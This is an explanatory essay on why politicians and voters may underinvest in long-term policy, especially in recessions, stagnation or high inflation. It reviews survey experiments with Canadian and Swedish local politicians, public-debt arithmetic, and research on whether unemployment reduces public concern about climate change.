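Politicians have to act on guesses about what voters want. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022. They asked them what to do about an imaginary bridge in very poor condition. Emergency repairs would keep it usable for another 10 years. A new bridge would last at least 60 years but take 5 years to build, during which drivers would need another route.

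Most politicians chose the new bridge in all three years. After the first year, the researchers rewrote the question to make the disruption sound worse, with serious congestion and "considerable frustration for residents". Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. It fell by about 11 points among politicians who answered both versions, so a change in who took part can't explain the drop. But this wasn't a clean experiment, because every politician got the new wording at the same time, and the rewritten question also shortened the emergency repairs from four months to ten weeks.

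In 2022 the researchers asked politicians, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether voters think about the short term or the long term when they vote. About 48 percent placed voters on the short-term side, 35 percent on the long-term side and 17 percent in the middle. Politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focused on the long term.

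The researchers couldn't randomly assign beliefs, so they can't show that politicians invest less because they think voters are short-sighted. Politicians who like new bridges may prefer to think that voters like them too. Sheffer and colleagues also suggest that politicians who think voters are impatient are more sensitive to short-term costs. The harsher wording reduced support for the new bridge by 13 points in that group and by 8 points among those who thought voters looked further ahead, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups responded differently.

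The date of the next election made no detectable difference, even when the researchers compared the same politician in different years. This result is surprising under theories in which politicians grow more short-sighted as the vote approaches. One explanation is that Canadian local politicians usually win re-election and have little to fear. Another is that voters forgive roadworks but wouldn't forgive a tax rise, which the question didn't mention. The effect might also appear only in the last few weeks of a campaign.

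The imaginary bridge may also be a poor test of this theory, because it would always open after the next election. Voters would have put up with six months of detours by the time they vote if the election is six months away, and three years of them if it is three years away. An ambitious politician could therefore have good reason to avoid the new bridge when the election is *distant*.

### Swedish councillors and the next election

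Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?*, tested politicians' motives more directly. They invited 12,257 Swedish local councillors to take a survey in the winter of 2020–21, and 3,925 replied. Most of the analysis covers the little over half whose parties were in the local governing coalition, since they have the most say over what gets built. Swedish municipalities set their own income tax and are responsible for water, local roads, waste and energy production, so their councillors regularly face choices about policy investment.

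Cronert and Nyman first asked politicians directly whether the ruling parties would win or lose votes if they cut investment to pay for popular spending or tax cuts, weakened climate policy for the same purpose, or invested more. On balance, the politicians thought that none of these would win votes, but they rated increased investment clearly higher than the other two. Politicians who were very unsure of staying in power were also over 50 percent more likely than safe ones to expect their coalition to raise investment in order to be re-elected.

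Politicians may not like to admit that elections influence such decisions, so Cronert and Nyman also used a list experiment, which measures how common an attitude is without requiring anyone to admit to holding it. The politicians imagined a proposal for a bike path and saw a list of possible drawbacks. They reported how many of the drawbacks would make them less likely to support the path, but not which ones.

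One group, chosen at random, saw four drawbacks:

- nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis
- the path would cross a natural habitat that deserved protection
- another party had proposed it
- many motorists had criticised it in a petition

The other group saw the same four drawbacks plus a fifth, that work wouldn't start until after the next election. The first group chose 1.76 drawbacks on average, and the second group chose 0.175 more. Because politicians were assigned to the groups at random, the difference must come from those who chose the fifth drawback. So about 17 percent of governing politicians would be more reluctant to support a project that starts after the election, with a margin of error from about 10 to 25 percent.

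On average, each of the other drawbacks put off 44 percent of politicians, so the election was a fairly minor concern. It mattered more to politicians with something to lose. Its effect was over three times as large among those who rated their chance of staying in power at about even as among those who felt certain.

The 17 percent is a share of politicians and doesn't measure how much more reluctant each of them would be. It may also be too low, because a programming error prevented anyone from answering "none". Some politicians who wanted to answer zero probably chose one instead, and this would have happened more often in the group with the shorter list, which narrows the gap between the groups. The 17 percent also may not have been thinking about votes. A politician could dislike the delay only because the next council can easily cancel a project that hasn't started by election day.

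Other answers in the survey suggest that politicians seriously worry about cancellation. Cronert and Nyman asked them how important various factors were in decisions about major investments. Politicians most often called wide support in the council and a low risk of reversal by a new government important, followed by support from local business. Fewer said the same of gains that voters would notice before the election, although a clear majority still did.

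Evidence from municipal spending supports the politicians' view that competition encourages investment. In an earlier study covering 1998 to 2018, Cronert and Nyman used swings in national polls to estimate the effect of competition, because these swings change a local coalition's chances for reasons that have little to do with its own record. Coalitions invested 0.2 to 0.25 percent of local GDP more when they had an even chance of staying in power than when they were certain to stay. The budget balance didn't change. Portuguese mayors also built more before close elections.

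These results may not apply everywhere. Sweden uses proportional representation, and Cronert and Nyman think politicians in countries like Britain may be more tempted to favour the short term. Cronert and Nyman also chose projects that cause little ideological conflict. Only 32 percent of the politicians responded, although the results barely changed after adjusting for the kinds of councillor who were less likely to reply.

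### Tax rises and postponed tax cuts

Most people dislike losing something more than they dislike missing out on an equal gain, a tendency psychologists call the endowment effect. A worker whose pay falls by $50 a week will usually be angrier than one who fails to get a $50 rise. If voters react to public money in the same way, a government can pay for an investment with less political risk by postponing a tax cut than by raising taxes.

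Cronert and Nyman tested this with a second experiment. Politicians read about a proposed power plant that would be cleaner than the existing one and produce more electricity. According to an official investigation, it would be worth more over its lifetime than it cost. One group read that the municipality would have to temporarily raise taxes or cut spending. The other read that it would have to postpone possible tax cuts and spending increases. On a five-step scale from −2 (very unlikely to support the plant) to +2 (very likely), the first group scored 0.48 lower than the second and, on average, leaned against the plant.

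The two ways of paying can cost taxpayers the same amount. Raising a 20 percent tax rate to 21 percent for a year costs them one percent of their taxable income, and so does keeping the rate at 20 percent for a year when it could have fallen to 19. A politician who supports the plant in one case and opposes it in the other seems to be reacting to how the cost looks.

A more sensible reading is that the two groups may have pictured councils in different financial health. A municipality that can afford to postpone tax cuts has money to spare, while one that has to raise taxes may not, and it is reasonable to be more careful with a poor council's money. Cronert and Nyman accept that the experiment can't show whether politicians were thinking of voters' dislike of losses or of some other difficulty. They did find signs that coalitions under financial pressure reacted more strongly against tax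 rises and spending cuts, but either reading could explain that.

In 289 Swedish municipalities between 1998 and 2018, investment was about 17 percent higher in years that followed a budget surplus than in years that followed a deficit. Part of the gap exists because richer or faster-growing municipalities have more surpluses and also build more. When Cronert and Nyman compared only years within the same four-year term of the same municipality, the gap shrank to about 7 percent. The surplus may not explain all of the remaining gap, since a new employer could bring in tax revenue and create a need for roads at the same time.

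## What does a weak economy add to the problem?

A weak economy changes what households and governments can afford and how secure politicians feel in office. Most of these changes make policy investment harder, but a few make it easier. The balance differs between recession, stagnation and high inflation.

### Households short of cash

An extra pound matters more to people the less money they have. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a household's well-being is the natural logarithm of the money it can spend. Losing 10 percent of its spending money then hurts a rich household as much as a poor one, so losing £100 hurts the poor household more.

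Suppose a policy costs each household £100 now and returns £40 a year in years 3 to 7. A fairly patient household discounts the future at 3 percent a year. If it has £1,000 to spare every year, paying the £100 lowers its well-being by ln(1,000/900), or 0.105. Each £40 later raises its well-being by ln(1,040/1,000), or 0.039. After discounting, the five payments together are worth 0.169, which is more than the 0.105 lost, so the household should support the policy.

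Suppose a recession leaves the household with only £400 to spare this year, and it expects to have £1,000 again by year 3. The benefit is still 0.169, but the cost rises to ln(400/300), or 0.288, so the household should refuse. With these numbers, it refuses whenever it has less than about £640 to spare now, even though it is as patient as before.

A household that expects to stay poor should accept the policy. If it has £400 to spare every year, the later payments also matter more to it, and together they are worth 0.411, well above the cost of 0.288. The refusal comes from a temporary fall in income, so the argument applies much better to recessions than to stagnation. This difference depends on the policy returning a fixed sum. If the policy instead raised spare income by 4 percent, the poor household would gain only £16 a year and should refuse.

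Borrowing could remove the conflict. If the household with £400 now and £1,000 later borrows the £100 at 3 percent and repays it in equal instalments in years 3 to 7, each instalment is about £23. The household then pays nothing now and gains about £17 in each of those years. The policy would be worth having at any interest rate below about 15 percent. People who have just lost a job often can't borrow on such terms, but a government could borrow for them and collect the £23 a year in tax.

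Some evidence suggests that people who seem impatient are partly just short of money. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2021) found that people's answers in experiments meant to measure patience in Mali varied with their savings and recent financial shocks. A loss of income may also have an effect of its own. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* compares people with exactly the same income, some of whom had just had a change in income, and finds that a recent loss makes people discount later payments more heavily.

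Those choices were about people's own money. Jacobs and Matthews's pension study found little sign of people delaying costs until they were better off. The household example shows that a patient voter could reasonably refuse a costly long-term policy in a recession, but it doesn't show that many voters think this way.

### Budgets when growth slows

Slow growth makes it harder for a government to keep its existing debt stable relative to GDP. Suppose a country has a debt of 100 and a yearly output of 100, and pays 3 percent interest after inflation. After a year, interest raises the debt to 103. If output also grows by 3 percent, the debt is still 100 percent of GDP, and the government only has to cover its other spending with taxes. If output grows by 1 percent, to 101, the debt must come down to 101 to keep the ratio stable. The government then needs a primary surplus of 2, meaning that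 its revenue must exceed its non-interest spending by 2.

CORE Econ's *Public debt*, a textbook chapter, derives the general rule. Let b be debt as a share of GDP, r the interest rate after inflation and g the growth rate of output. Each year interest adds r × b to the debt ratio, and growth takes away about g × b. To keep the ratio stable, the government needs a primary surplus of roughly

(r − g) × b

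If debt is 100 percent of GDP and the interest rate is 3 percent, a fall in growth from 3 to 1 percent means the government needs a primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP, up from zero, to keep the debt ratio stable. With half the debt, it would need a surplus of only 1 percent.

That money buys nothing new, and the government has to find it every year. Jacques found that governments tend to cut infrastructure and research, so some of the money may come from there. Slow growth also leads to fewer budget surpluses, which Swedish councillors preferred to tax rises as a way to pay for investment.

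A recession does less lasting damage than stagnation. If output falls by 3 percent for one year and then grows at 3 percent again, the debt ratio rises from 100 to about 106 percent and stays there, ignoring lost tax revenue. If growth remains at 1 percent and the government never runs a surplus, the ratio reaches about 148 percent after twenty years and keeps rising. A government with good credit can therefore borrow to get through a recession, and even to build a flood barrier at the same time. It can't keep doing this indefinitely under stagnation unless interest rates also fall.

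In *Prepare developed democracies for long-run economic slowdowns*, Burgess, Carrico and colleagues (2021) argue that rich democracies should expect this problem because ageing populations, slower innovation and the shift from goods to services will all hold growth back. They cite a survey of leading macroeconomists in which the median forecast for American growth per person was 1.5 percent a year this century, compared with 2 percent in the last. Governments have also tended to overestimate growth. In the United States, in years when growth fell short of the official forecast, revenue also fell short and the deficit was larger than planned.

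Japan and Italy have already had decades of growth averaging below 1 percent. Debt passed 100 percent of GDP in Italy and 200 percent in Japan. Yet Burgess and colleagues note that both governments were spending a smaller share of GDP on interest than in the mid-1990s, when they owed less, because interest rates had fallen. Lower rates help because, under the rule, the required surplus doesn't change if r falls as much as g.

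Interest rates have since risen. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) report in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* that the average ten-year borrowing cost of the G7 governments rose by over a percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. They project that the US government's interest payments will rise from 2.8 percent of GDP before the pandemic to 5.7 percent in 2031, about as much as the country will spend on Social Security.

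Governments worldwide run a combined primary deficit of about 3.3 percent of GDP, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes calculate that it would have to fall to about 2.6 percent to stabilise the ratio of debt to GDP this year. The ratio can be stable with a primary deficit only if economic growth exceeds the interest rate on government debt, so this must be true for the world as a whole, though the IMF has called the margin narrow. Part of the rise in interest rates reflects an expectation that AI will speed up growth. If that expectation is right, growth will rise along with interest rates, and the forecasts of slow growth this century will look too pessimistic.

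### Incumbents in trouble

Voters tend to blame the incumbent for a weak economy, even if the incumbent didn't cause it. Whether this makes a government more cautious depends on how much trouble it is in.

Suppose an unpopular policy costs the government 2 points of its winning margin, and that the result on election day typically differs from the forecast by about 5 points in either direction. (More exactly, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.)

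| Expected margin without the policy | Chance of winning without it | Chance of winning with it | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points ahead | 92% | 84% | 8 |
| 1 point ahead | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| 8 points behind | 5% | 2% | 3 |

A downturn that turns a safe government into one facing a close race doubles the electoral risk of the policy. A slump that makes defeat almost certain nearly removes that risk, because the government has little left to lose. But a government that expects to lose may not want to invest either, because, as Alesina and Tabellini argued, it won't want to leave money to a successor who will spend it on what it sees as the wrong things. Electoral risk also isn't all that matters to politicians, since the Swedish councils that faced close races invested more than the safe ones.

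A weak economy may also increase doubt about government. Burgess and colleagues cite studies that associate slow growth and economic shocks with falling trust between people and weaker support for democratic institutions, although one study of Latin America found that recessions increased trust. If doubt is the main reason people discount distant benefits, as Jacobs and Matthews concluded, lower trust in government would make voters look more short-sighted. In the United States, the share of people who trust the federal government fell from nearly 80 percent in the mid-1960s to below 20 percent in recent years. Growth per person peaked at around the same time as trust, but so much else changed over those sixty years that this is weak evidence of a link between the two.

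### When one group's gain looks like another's loss

Growth lets a government impose a cost without leaving people worse off than they were last year. Suppose a family with an income of £30,000 faces a new tax of £300 a year. If its income grows by 2 percent, it gains £600 and is still £300 better off after paying the tax. If its income doesn't grow, the tax leaves it £300 worse off, and it has to give up something it is used to having.

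Burgess and colleagues call a completely stagnant economy "zero-sum, at least in dollar terms", meaning that one person can gain only if another loses. This is true if total income is fixed, but a good policy investment is meant to increase total income later. Even so, a voter who has seen average incomes stand still for twenty years may reasonably suspect that the promised gain will go to someone else. That suspicion may be stronger after a financial crisis, when politics tends to polarise.

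In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 Americans whether some people's gains tend to come at others' expense, for example between income classes or trading countries. They also used a survey covering 72 countries to compare people who grew up in better and worse economic times. After accounting for differences between countries and birth years, they found that people who experienced more growth in their first twenty years were less inclined to see the world in this zero-sum way. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, which the researchers attribute to slower growth during the younger group's childhoods.

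An effect that forms during childhood can't explain why voters would turn against a carbon tax in one bad year, but it could matter after decades of stagnation. In the American survey, zero-sum thinkers were more favourable to redistribution and universal health care and less favourable to immigration, so they don't simply oppose costly policies. They might support a flood barrier if the rich paid for it but resist one that everybody paid for. This is a guess, because Chinoy and colleagues didn't ask about policies with delayed benefits.

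*The Moral Case for Growth* (Friedman 2005) argues that growth makes societies more tolerant, fair and democratic, and that stagnation does the reverse. *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (Friedman 2007) explains how this might work. People judge their living standards against their own past and against the people around them, and doing well on one comparison partly makes up for doing badly on the other. When most people are living better than they used to, and expect this to continue, they care less about staying ahead of their neighbours, so they feel less threatened by immigrants and minorities and are more willing to help the poor. When incomes stagnate, people can feel successful only by getting ahead of others.

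Friedman supports this with examples from American history. The United States restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and reformed those laws in 1965, during what was then its longest economic expansion. Hostility to immigrants returned when incomes stagnated in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Growth also has to reach most people. According to Friedman, after inflation, the average worker in American business earned 16 percent less a week in 2004 than thirty-odd years earlier, even though the economy had grown.

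Friedman lists several exceptions himself. The United States became more open and democratic during the Depression of the 1930s, and he thinks this may be because the distress was so widespread that people felt they were all in the same trouble. Other exceptions are Bismarck's introduction of social insurance in Germany in the 1880s and the Asquith government's reforms in Britain before the First World War. Friedman replies that he is describing a tendency, not a law, which is fair. But long-lasting social programmes are prominent among these exceptions, and they are closer to policy investment than immigration law is.

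The American pension reforms of 1977 and 1983 are a further problem for extending Friedman's argument to policy investment. Jacobs counts them as large investments, and they fall in the middle of the period from the early 1970s to the early 1990s that Friedman describes as stagnation for most Americans. Friedman's evidence also mostly concerns generosity towards poor people or immigrants, which may be different from willingness to pay for the future. Chinoy and colleagues complicate even the evidence on generosity, because the zero-sum thinking they associate with slow growth goes with more support for redistribution.

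### Idle workers and cheap loans

Some long-term projects are less of a burden in a recession. Building a flood barrier normally takes workers away from other jobs, and society loses whatever they would have produced there. If half of the workers would otherwise have been unemployed, society loses only about half as much. The government may pay the same amount for the barrier, but it saves on unemployment benefits and collects some of the wages back in tax.

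Government spending may also help the economy recover. Burgess and colleagues cite research on the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when countries that cut their budgets did worse than forecasters had expected and countries that spent more did better. This argument supports policies that involve building things, but does little for a carbon price or a higher pension age. The argument is also weaker under stagnation, because an economy can grow slowly for decades with few people out of work, as in Japan, where youth unemployment was only 4 percent in 2019.

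Borrowing is sometimes cheaper in bad times too. In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates*, Blanchard argues that interest rates on safe American debt have usually been below the growth rate. When they are, a government can run a permanent primary deficit without raising its debt ratio. With growth of 3 percent, interest of 1 percent and debt at 50 percent of GDP, CORE Econ puts that deficit at 1 percent of GDP. Blanchard adds that debt can still do harm by reducing the private capital that people build up.

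The argument depended on interest rates staying low, but they can change a lot in a few months, as their rise in 2026 shows. The argument fails completely in a debt crisis, because lenders who fear that a government won't repay charge it higher interest just as its economy shrinks.

### Turbulence and re-election

Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, give a less obvious reason why bad times might encourage investment. In their model, a country's performance before the election is

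performance = ability + effort − investment + luck

As in Rogoff's model, voters want an able leader and can't see investment, so investing more can make an incumbent look incompetent. They see only total performance and re-elect the incumbent if it is at least as good as they would expect from an average politician.

Voters in the model expect the incumbent to invest too little and allow for it, so underinvesting gains the incumbent nothing, and the chance of re-election is one half. But an incumbent who invested the right amount would deliver worse short-term results than voters expect and would probably lose. The incumbent therefore underinvests even though voters aren't fooled.

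Turbulence weakens this trap because it makes the election depend more on luck and less on what the politician does. Suppose ability and luck together have a standard deviation of 5. Each additional unit of investment then lowers the chance of re-election by about 8 percentage points. If a more turbulent economy doubles the standard deviation to 10, the loss is only about 4 points, so the politician has less reason to avoid investing.

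Politicians also put in less effort, because it too is less likely to change the result. And voters find it harder to tell good leaders from lucky ones. Bonfiglioli and Gancia therefore conclude that, in their model, turbulence always raises investment but may leave the country worse off. Turbulence does more good when long-term policies matter a lot compared with effort and with choosing the right leader.

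They also looked at 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000, measuring turbulence by how much output had swung around its normal level over the previous five years. When the standard deviation of those swings was one percentage point higher, the yearly change in the budget deficit was then lower by 0.35 percent of GDP. For the average country, that meant the deficit fell by 0.15 percent of GDP a year instead of rising by 0.2 percent. The result held after they allowed for economic growth, budget crises and elections.

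This is consistent with the model but far from confirms it. A government in an unstable economy has a good reason to save for the next shock, whatever voters think, and cutting a deficit isn't necessarily an investment. Turbulence is also different from weakness. A recession usually brings both, but an economy that reliably grows by half a percent a year is weak without being turbulent, so politicians get none of this protection from stagnation.

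Uncertainty can also make voters block a policy that would help most of them, as Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 40 know a reform will gain them £100. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain £100 and 40 will lose £100, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each is twice as likely to lose as to gain, so all 60 vote no and the reform fails, even though 60 of the 100 voters would have gained. A recession probably adds to this uncertainty because more people are unsure whether they will keep their jobs, so turbulence may make voters more wary even as it makes politicians braver.

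### High inflation

High inflation has some of the same effects as a recession but few of its advantages. A household whose pay lags behind prices has less to spare until its pay catches up, so it may refuse a costly policy for the reason given in the household example. Central banks usually raise interest rates to bring inflation down, which makes it harder for that household to borrow. If few workers are idle, a large building programme competes with private employers for staff and pushes prices up further.

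Government debt is the exception, at least at first, because inflation can shrink it relative to output. Suppose lenders expect 2 percent inflation and accept 5 percent interest. If inflation turns out to be 6 percent and output grows by 1 percent, a debt of 100 rises to 105 while output in money terms rises from 100 to about 107. Debt falls from 100 to about 98 percent of output without any surplus. But as CORE Econ explains, only unexpected inflation normally has this effect, because lenders who expect inflation demand higher interest. Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that several rich countries now refinance more of their debt with short-term loans, so higher interest rates affect their budgets sooner.

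Inflation also creates demands for immediate relief. In Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026), Valdes estimates that governments have responded to that year's oil shock with subsidies and tax cuts worth about 0.5 percent of GDP on average. Fully shielding consumers from the price rise would cost between 1 and 1.5 percent of GDP. People would then keep using as much oil as before, which would push the world price higher. Such subsidies compete with long-term projects for money and work against a carbon price, which is meant to make people use less oil.

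## Do people turn against climate policy when unemployment rises?

Climate policy is the best-studied test of whether hard times change what the public wants. Between April 2008 and October 2009, as unemployment doubled to 10 percent, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence that the earth is warming fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 44 to 35 percent. Some researchers blame the recession for both declines, and others blame Republican politicians, who turned against climate policy in the same years.

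The fall in belief is surprising, because fear of losing a job is a good reason to oppose a carbon tax but not a reason to doubt that the planet is warming. Belief (whether people think climate change is real) is therefore worth separating from priority (how they rank it against other problems) and willingness to pay. The evidence that unemployment lowers the priority people give climate change is fairly good. The evidence that it changes belief is weaker, and few of the studies measure willingness to pay directly.

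### The case against the recession

Kahn and Kotchen (2010) published the first detailed estimates in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*. They compared national surveys of 2,189 people in October 2008 and 1,001 different people around the start of 2010. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state, residents were 3.4 percentage points less likely to think global warming was happening. They also wanted the country to do less about it and were less supportive of regulating carbon dioxide. In California, fewer than 2 percent of people named the environment as the state's most important issue, and that share fell by more than half where county unemployment rose by about three percentage points.

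But a lot else changed between the surveys. Suppose unemployment rises by 6 points in one state and by 2 in another, and belief falls by 14 points in both because of something on national television. Unemployment made no difference, since the state with three times the rise saw the same fall in belief. But if we ignore the date and use only unemployment to explain both falls, the best fit is a loss of 2.8 points of belief for each one-point rise in unemployment.

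The remedy is to control for any nationwide change and test only whether belief fell further where unemployment rose further. When Kahn and Kotchen did this, the results from both the national and Californian surveys were no longer statistically significant. They suspect that unemployment rose too evenly across the states for the test to detect an effect.

Their evidence from Google searches holds up better. Using weekly data from 2004 to 2010, and allowing for nationwide changes from month to month, they found that people searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment" when their state's unemployment rose. But searches measure attention, and people can stop looking something up while still believing in it. Kahn seems to agree. He told Aton (2020), in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, that recessions distract people from long-term issues rather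 than turn them into climate deniers.

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal, who studied polls from the United States and Europe in 2012, think the recession reduced belief in climate change. According to UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*, about 60 percent of Americans said warming had begun when unemployment was 4.5 percent, and about 50 percent when it was 10 percent. Scruggs thinks this is because many people believe fighting climate change means holding back the economy. When the economy is already weak, they find it easier to doubt the problem than to accept it and refuse to act.

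The broadest evidence on whether people put the environment before the economy comes from *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection* (Kenny, 2019). The World Values Survey asks people to choose between protecting the environment, even if it slows growth and some jobs are lost, and putting growth and jobs first. Kenny compared answers from before the recession (2004–2007) and after it (2010–2014) in about twenty countries. The share choosing the environment fell by 28 percentage points in Spain, where unemployment rose sharply, and rose by 21 points in Hong Kong. With other variables held at their averages, the estimated chance of choosing the environment was 62 percent at 3.5 percent unemployment and 45 percent at 12.5 percent, a drop of nearly two points for each additional point of unemployment.

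Growth rates and GDP per person made no detectable difference once Kenny allowed for unemployment. This may be because unemployment is the figure people hear about and fear, whereas GDP can grow without making the average worker feel any safer. (A master's thesis by Newbury (2020), *Do Environmental Attitudes Track Business Cycles?*, disagrees. In European surveys from 2002 to 2017, lower GDP per person also went with less concern for the environment and fewer votes for green parties.)

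The survey question mentions jobs, so some people who changed their answer may care about the environment as much as before. Giving up "some jobs" is a bigger sacrifice when a fifth of the workforce is unemployed. A person who accepts the trade at 4 percent unemployment and refuses it at 20 percent can be consistent, like a household that turns down a good investment in a year when it is short of cash.

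### Interviewing the same people twice

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, who followed 1,043 Americans from 2008 to 2011, reached a different conclusion in 2017. People whose own finances or local economies had suffered more were no more likely than others to stop believing in climate change or to give it less priority. NCEL, an association of American state legislators, reports in its summary, *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, that changes in belief were instead strongly correlated with changes in how the person's representative in Congress voted on the environment.

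Surveying the same people twice can give a different answer from surveying two separate samples, because separate samples contain different people. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of everyone else believe in climate change. If Democrats make up 52 percent of a state's first sample and 44 percent of its second, measured belief falls by about 3 points even though nobody has changed their mind. That is nearly as large as the fall Kahn and Kotchen attribute to a one-point rise in unemployment. Large samples and statistical adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove differences that the survey didn't measure. When researchers interview the same person twice, most of those differences cancel out.

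About half of the people who completed this panel survey's 2008 interviews were missing in 2011, although Mildenberger and Leiserowitz report that this didn't affect their results. A more serious limitation is that comparing people the recession hit hard with people it didn't can't detect pessimism that affected both groups. A teacher with a secure job in Nebraska watches the same news about layoffs as a car worker in Michigan. Kahn and Kotchen show that American television gave much more time to unemployment than to global warming from late 2008 on. Kenny, whose panel study of New Zealand also found no effect of people's finances, thinks the recession may have affected opinion indirectly, by crowding the environment out of public debate.

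The evidence for political cues has a similar weakness, because representatives follow voters' opinions as well as shape them. In the 2010 election, dozens of Democratic districts elected Republicans. A district that had turned against climate policy for any reason could elect a representative who voted against it, which would produce the same correlation.

Aton describes how Republicans went from backing John McCain's climate proposals in 2008 to denouncing "Climategate", the leak of climate scientists' emails, as proof of a hoax. The leak can't explain the fall in belief from 71 to 57 percent, because it happened in November 2009, after the second of the two polls. The fight over a cap-and-trade bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2009 is a more likely cause. Opponents of the bill said it would raise energy prices, which is presumably a more persuasive argument in a recession.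 If so, the recession made the political opposition more effective, and it may not be possible to say how much of the fall was due to each.

Party cues also can't easily explain why Democrats' views shifted. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes*, an analysis of American surveys from 2006 to 2014, finds that economic risk made denial of climate change more likely among Democrats as well as Republicans. Democrats in places with high unemployment are unlikely to have been following Republican leaders.

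### Workers and their jobs

Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, also followed the same Americans over time, but did find an effect. Among people working or looking for work, a one-point rise in local unemployment made them three to five percentage points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. The views of other people, such as retirees and students, hardly changed. A publisher's summary, *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), presents this as reconciling the two camps, with each right about a different group.

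Including people outside the labour force, such as pensioners, would dilute the effect by only about a third, which isn't enough to explain why Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found so little effect. About 65 percent of American adults were in the labour force at the time, so an effect of 4 points among them would still average 2.6 points over all adults.

The size of the estimate is also a problem. National unemployment rose by about 5 points between the 2008 and 2009 polls. If each point really lowered belief among people in the labour force by 3 to 5 points, belief among all adults should have fallen by 10 to 16 points. It actually fell by 14, so unemployment could account for the whole drop, leaving politicians with little or no influence. More likely, the estimate is too high or doesn't apply to such a large and sudden rise. Meyer's panel covers the years after the recession, when unemployment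 was mostly falling, so its results may apply better to recoveries than to slumps.

The wording of the survey question could explain part of the disagreement. *Facing the Hard Truth* (Campa and Szucs, 2026) prints the climate question from the Cooperative Election Study, the survey project that Meyer's panel comes from. People choose among five statements. The two that count as belief both call for action, and the next says that more research is needed before doing anything. Someone who accepts the science but thinks the country can't afford to act this year has no suitable answer and may well pick the statement about research. The survey would then record a drop in willingness to pay as a drop in belief.

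Campa and Szucs use this question to show that the effect of job losses depends on which jobs disappear. Of the 84 American counties they studied, all of which had more than 300 coal-mining jobs in 2012, 48 lost at least half of those jobs by 2020. The share of people who believe in climate change rose by about 10 points more over the decade in those 48 counties than in the others (the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 20 points). Mass layoffs in manufacturing had no detectable effect. Campa and Szucs think people who live off coal avoid believing in climate change because it would make them think worse of themselves, and that they lose this motive when the mine closes. This is close to Scruggs's idea that people doubt what they would be worse off accepting, but here a local slump raises belief.

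The manufacturing result doesn't rule out a temporary effect, since some of the layoffs happened years before the 2022 survey. But another of their findings favours the politicians' side of the dispute. In the coal counties, Republicans were 22 points less likely than otherwise similar people to believe in climate change in 2012, and 44 points less likely in 2022. American unemployment fell by more than half over that decade, so a weak job market can't have widened the gap.

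### The pandemic as a test

Another possible explanation for the studies' different results is that only very large shocks matter. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, tested this with a large British panel that answered the same questions in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (full priority for economic growth) to 10 (full priority for the environment), the average answer fell by about 0.26 points. The share naming climate change or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

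These changes are small given one of the sharpest falls in output in British history. The government was paying the wages of millions of idle workers, so unemployment hardly rose, and the study in effect tests lost output and fear. Fear does seem to have mattered, since people who kept their jobs moved towards prioritising the economy, while people who were unemployed both times moved towards the environment. Beiser-McGrath compares this to loss aversion, in which people defend what they still have. The shift towards the economy was also large among people who had felt able to pay their bills before the pandemic and no longer did.

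A panel doesn't solve the dating problem here, because the pandemic hit everyone at once and left no unaffected group to compare with. Climate protesters had filled central London the month before the first interviews, so concern may have been unusually high at the start. People could also name only one issue as the most important. If a million people switch their answer to the virus, other issues must lose a million answers between them, even if nobody cares less about any of them.

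The University of Edinburgh's *Climate change concern unaffected by pandemic* describes another British panel, of 1,858 people, over nearly the same period. Neither their concern about climate change nor their belief in its severity declined over 14 months that included the first three months of lockdown. The two panels are compatible if the pandemic made climate change a slightly lower priority for people without changing what they thought of it. That would also fit the Google searches and Kenny's survey results, and it would suggest that the American fall in belief had more to do with politics than with the economy.

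### When prices rise

Since 2021, most people in rich countries have experienced bad times as high prices rather than lost jobs. American polls in 2022 showed the same split between support and priority. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Environmental Polling Roundup* (2022) reports that majorities of voters across the political spectrum still backed expanding clean energy, but that voters gave global warming a lower priority as their attention shifted to the economy and the coming election.

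In Britain, support for climate policies has fallen. Ipsos' *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* describes surveys from August 2021 to August 2025. The share of people who want the country to reach net zero emissions sooner than the official target of 2050 fell from 54 to 29 percent, though 64 percent still want to reach it by 2050. Support for subsidising electric cars, even if it might mean higher fuel duty, fell from 51 to 34 percent, and support for taxing foods according to their environmental damage fell from 46 to 32 percent. The share of people at least fairly worried about climate change fell less, from 83 to 72 percent.

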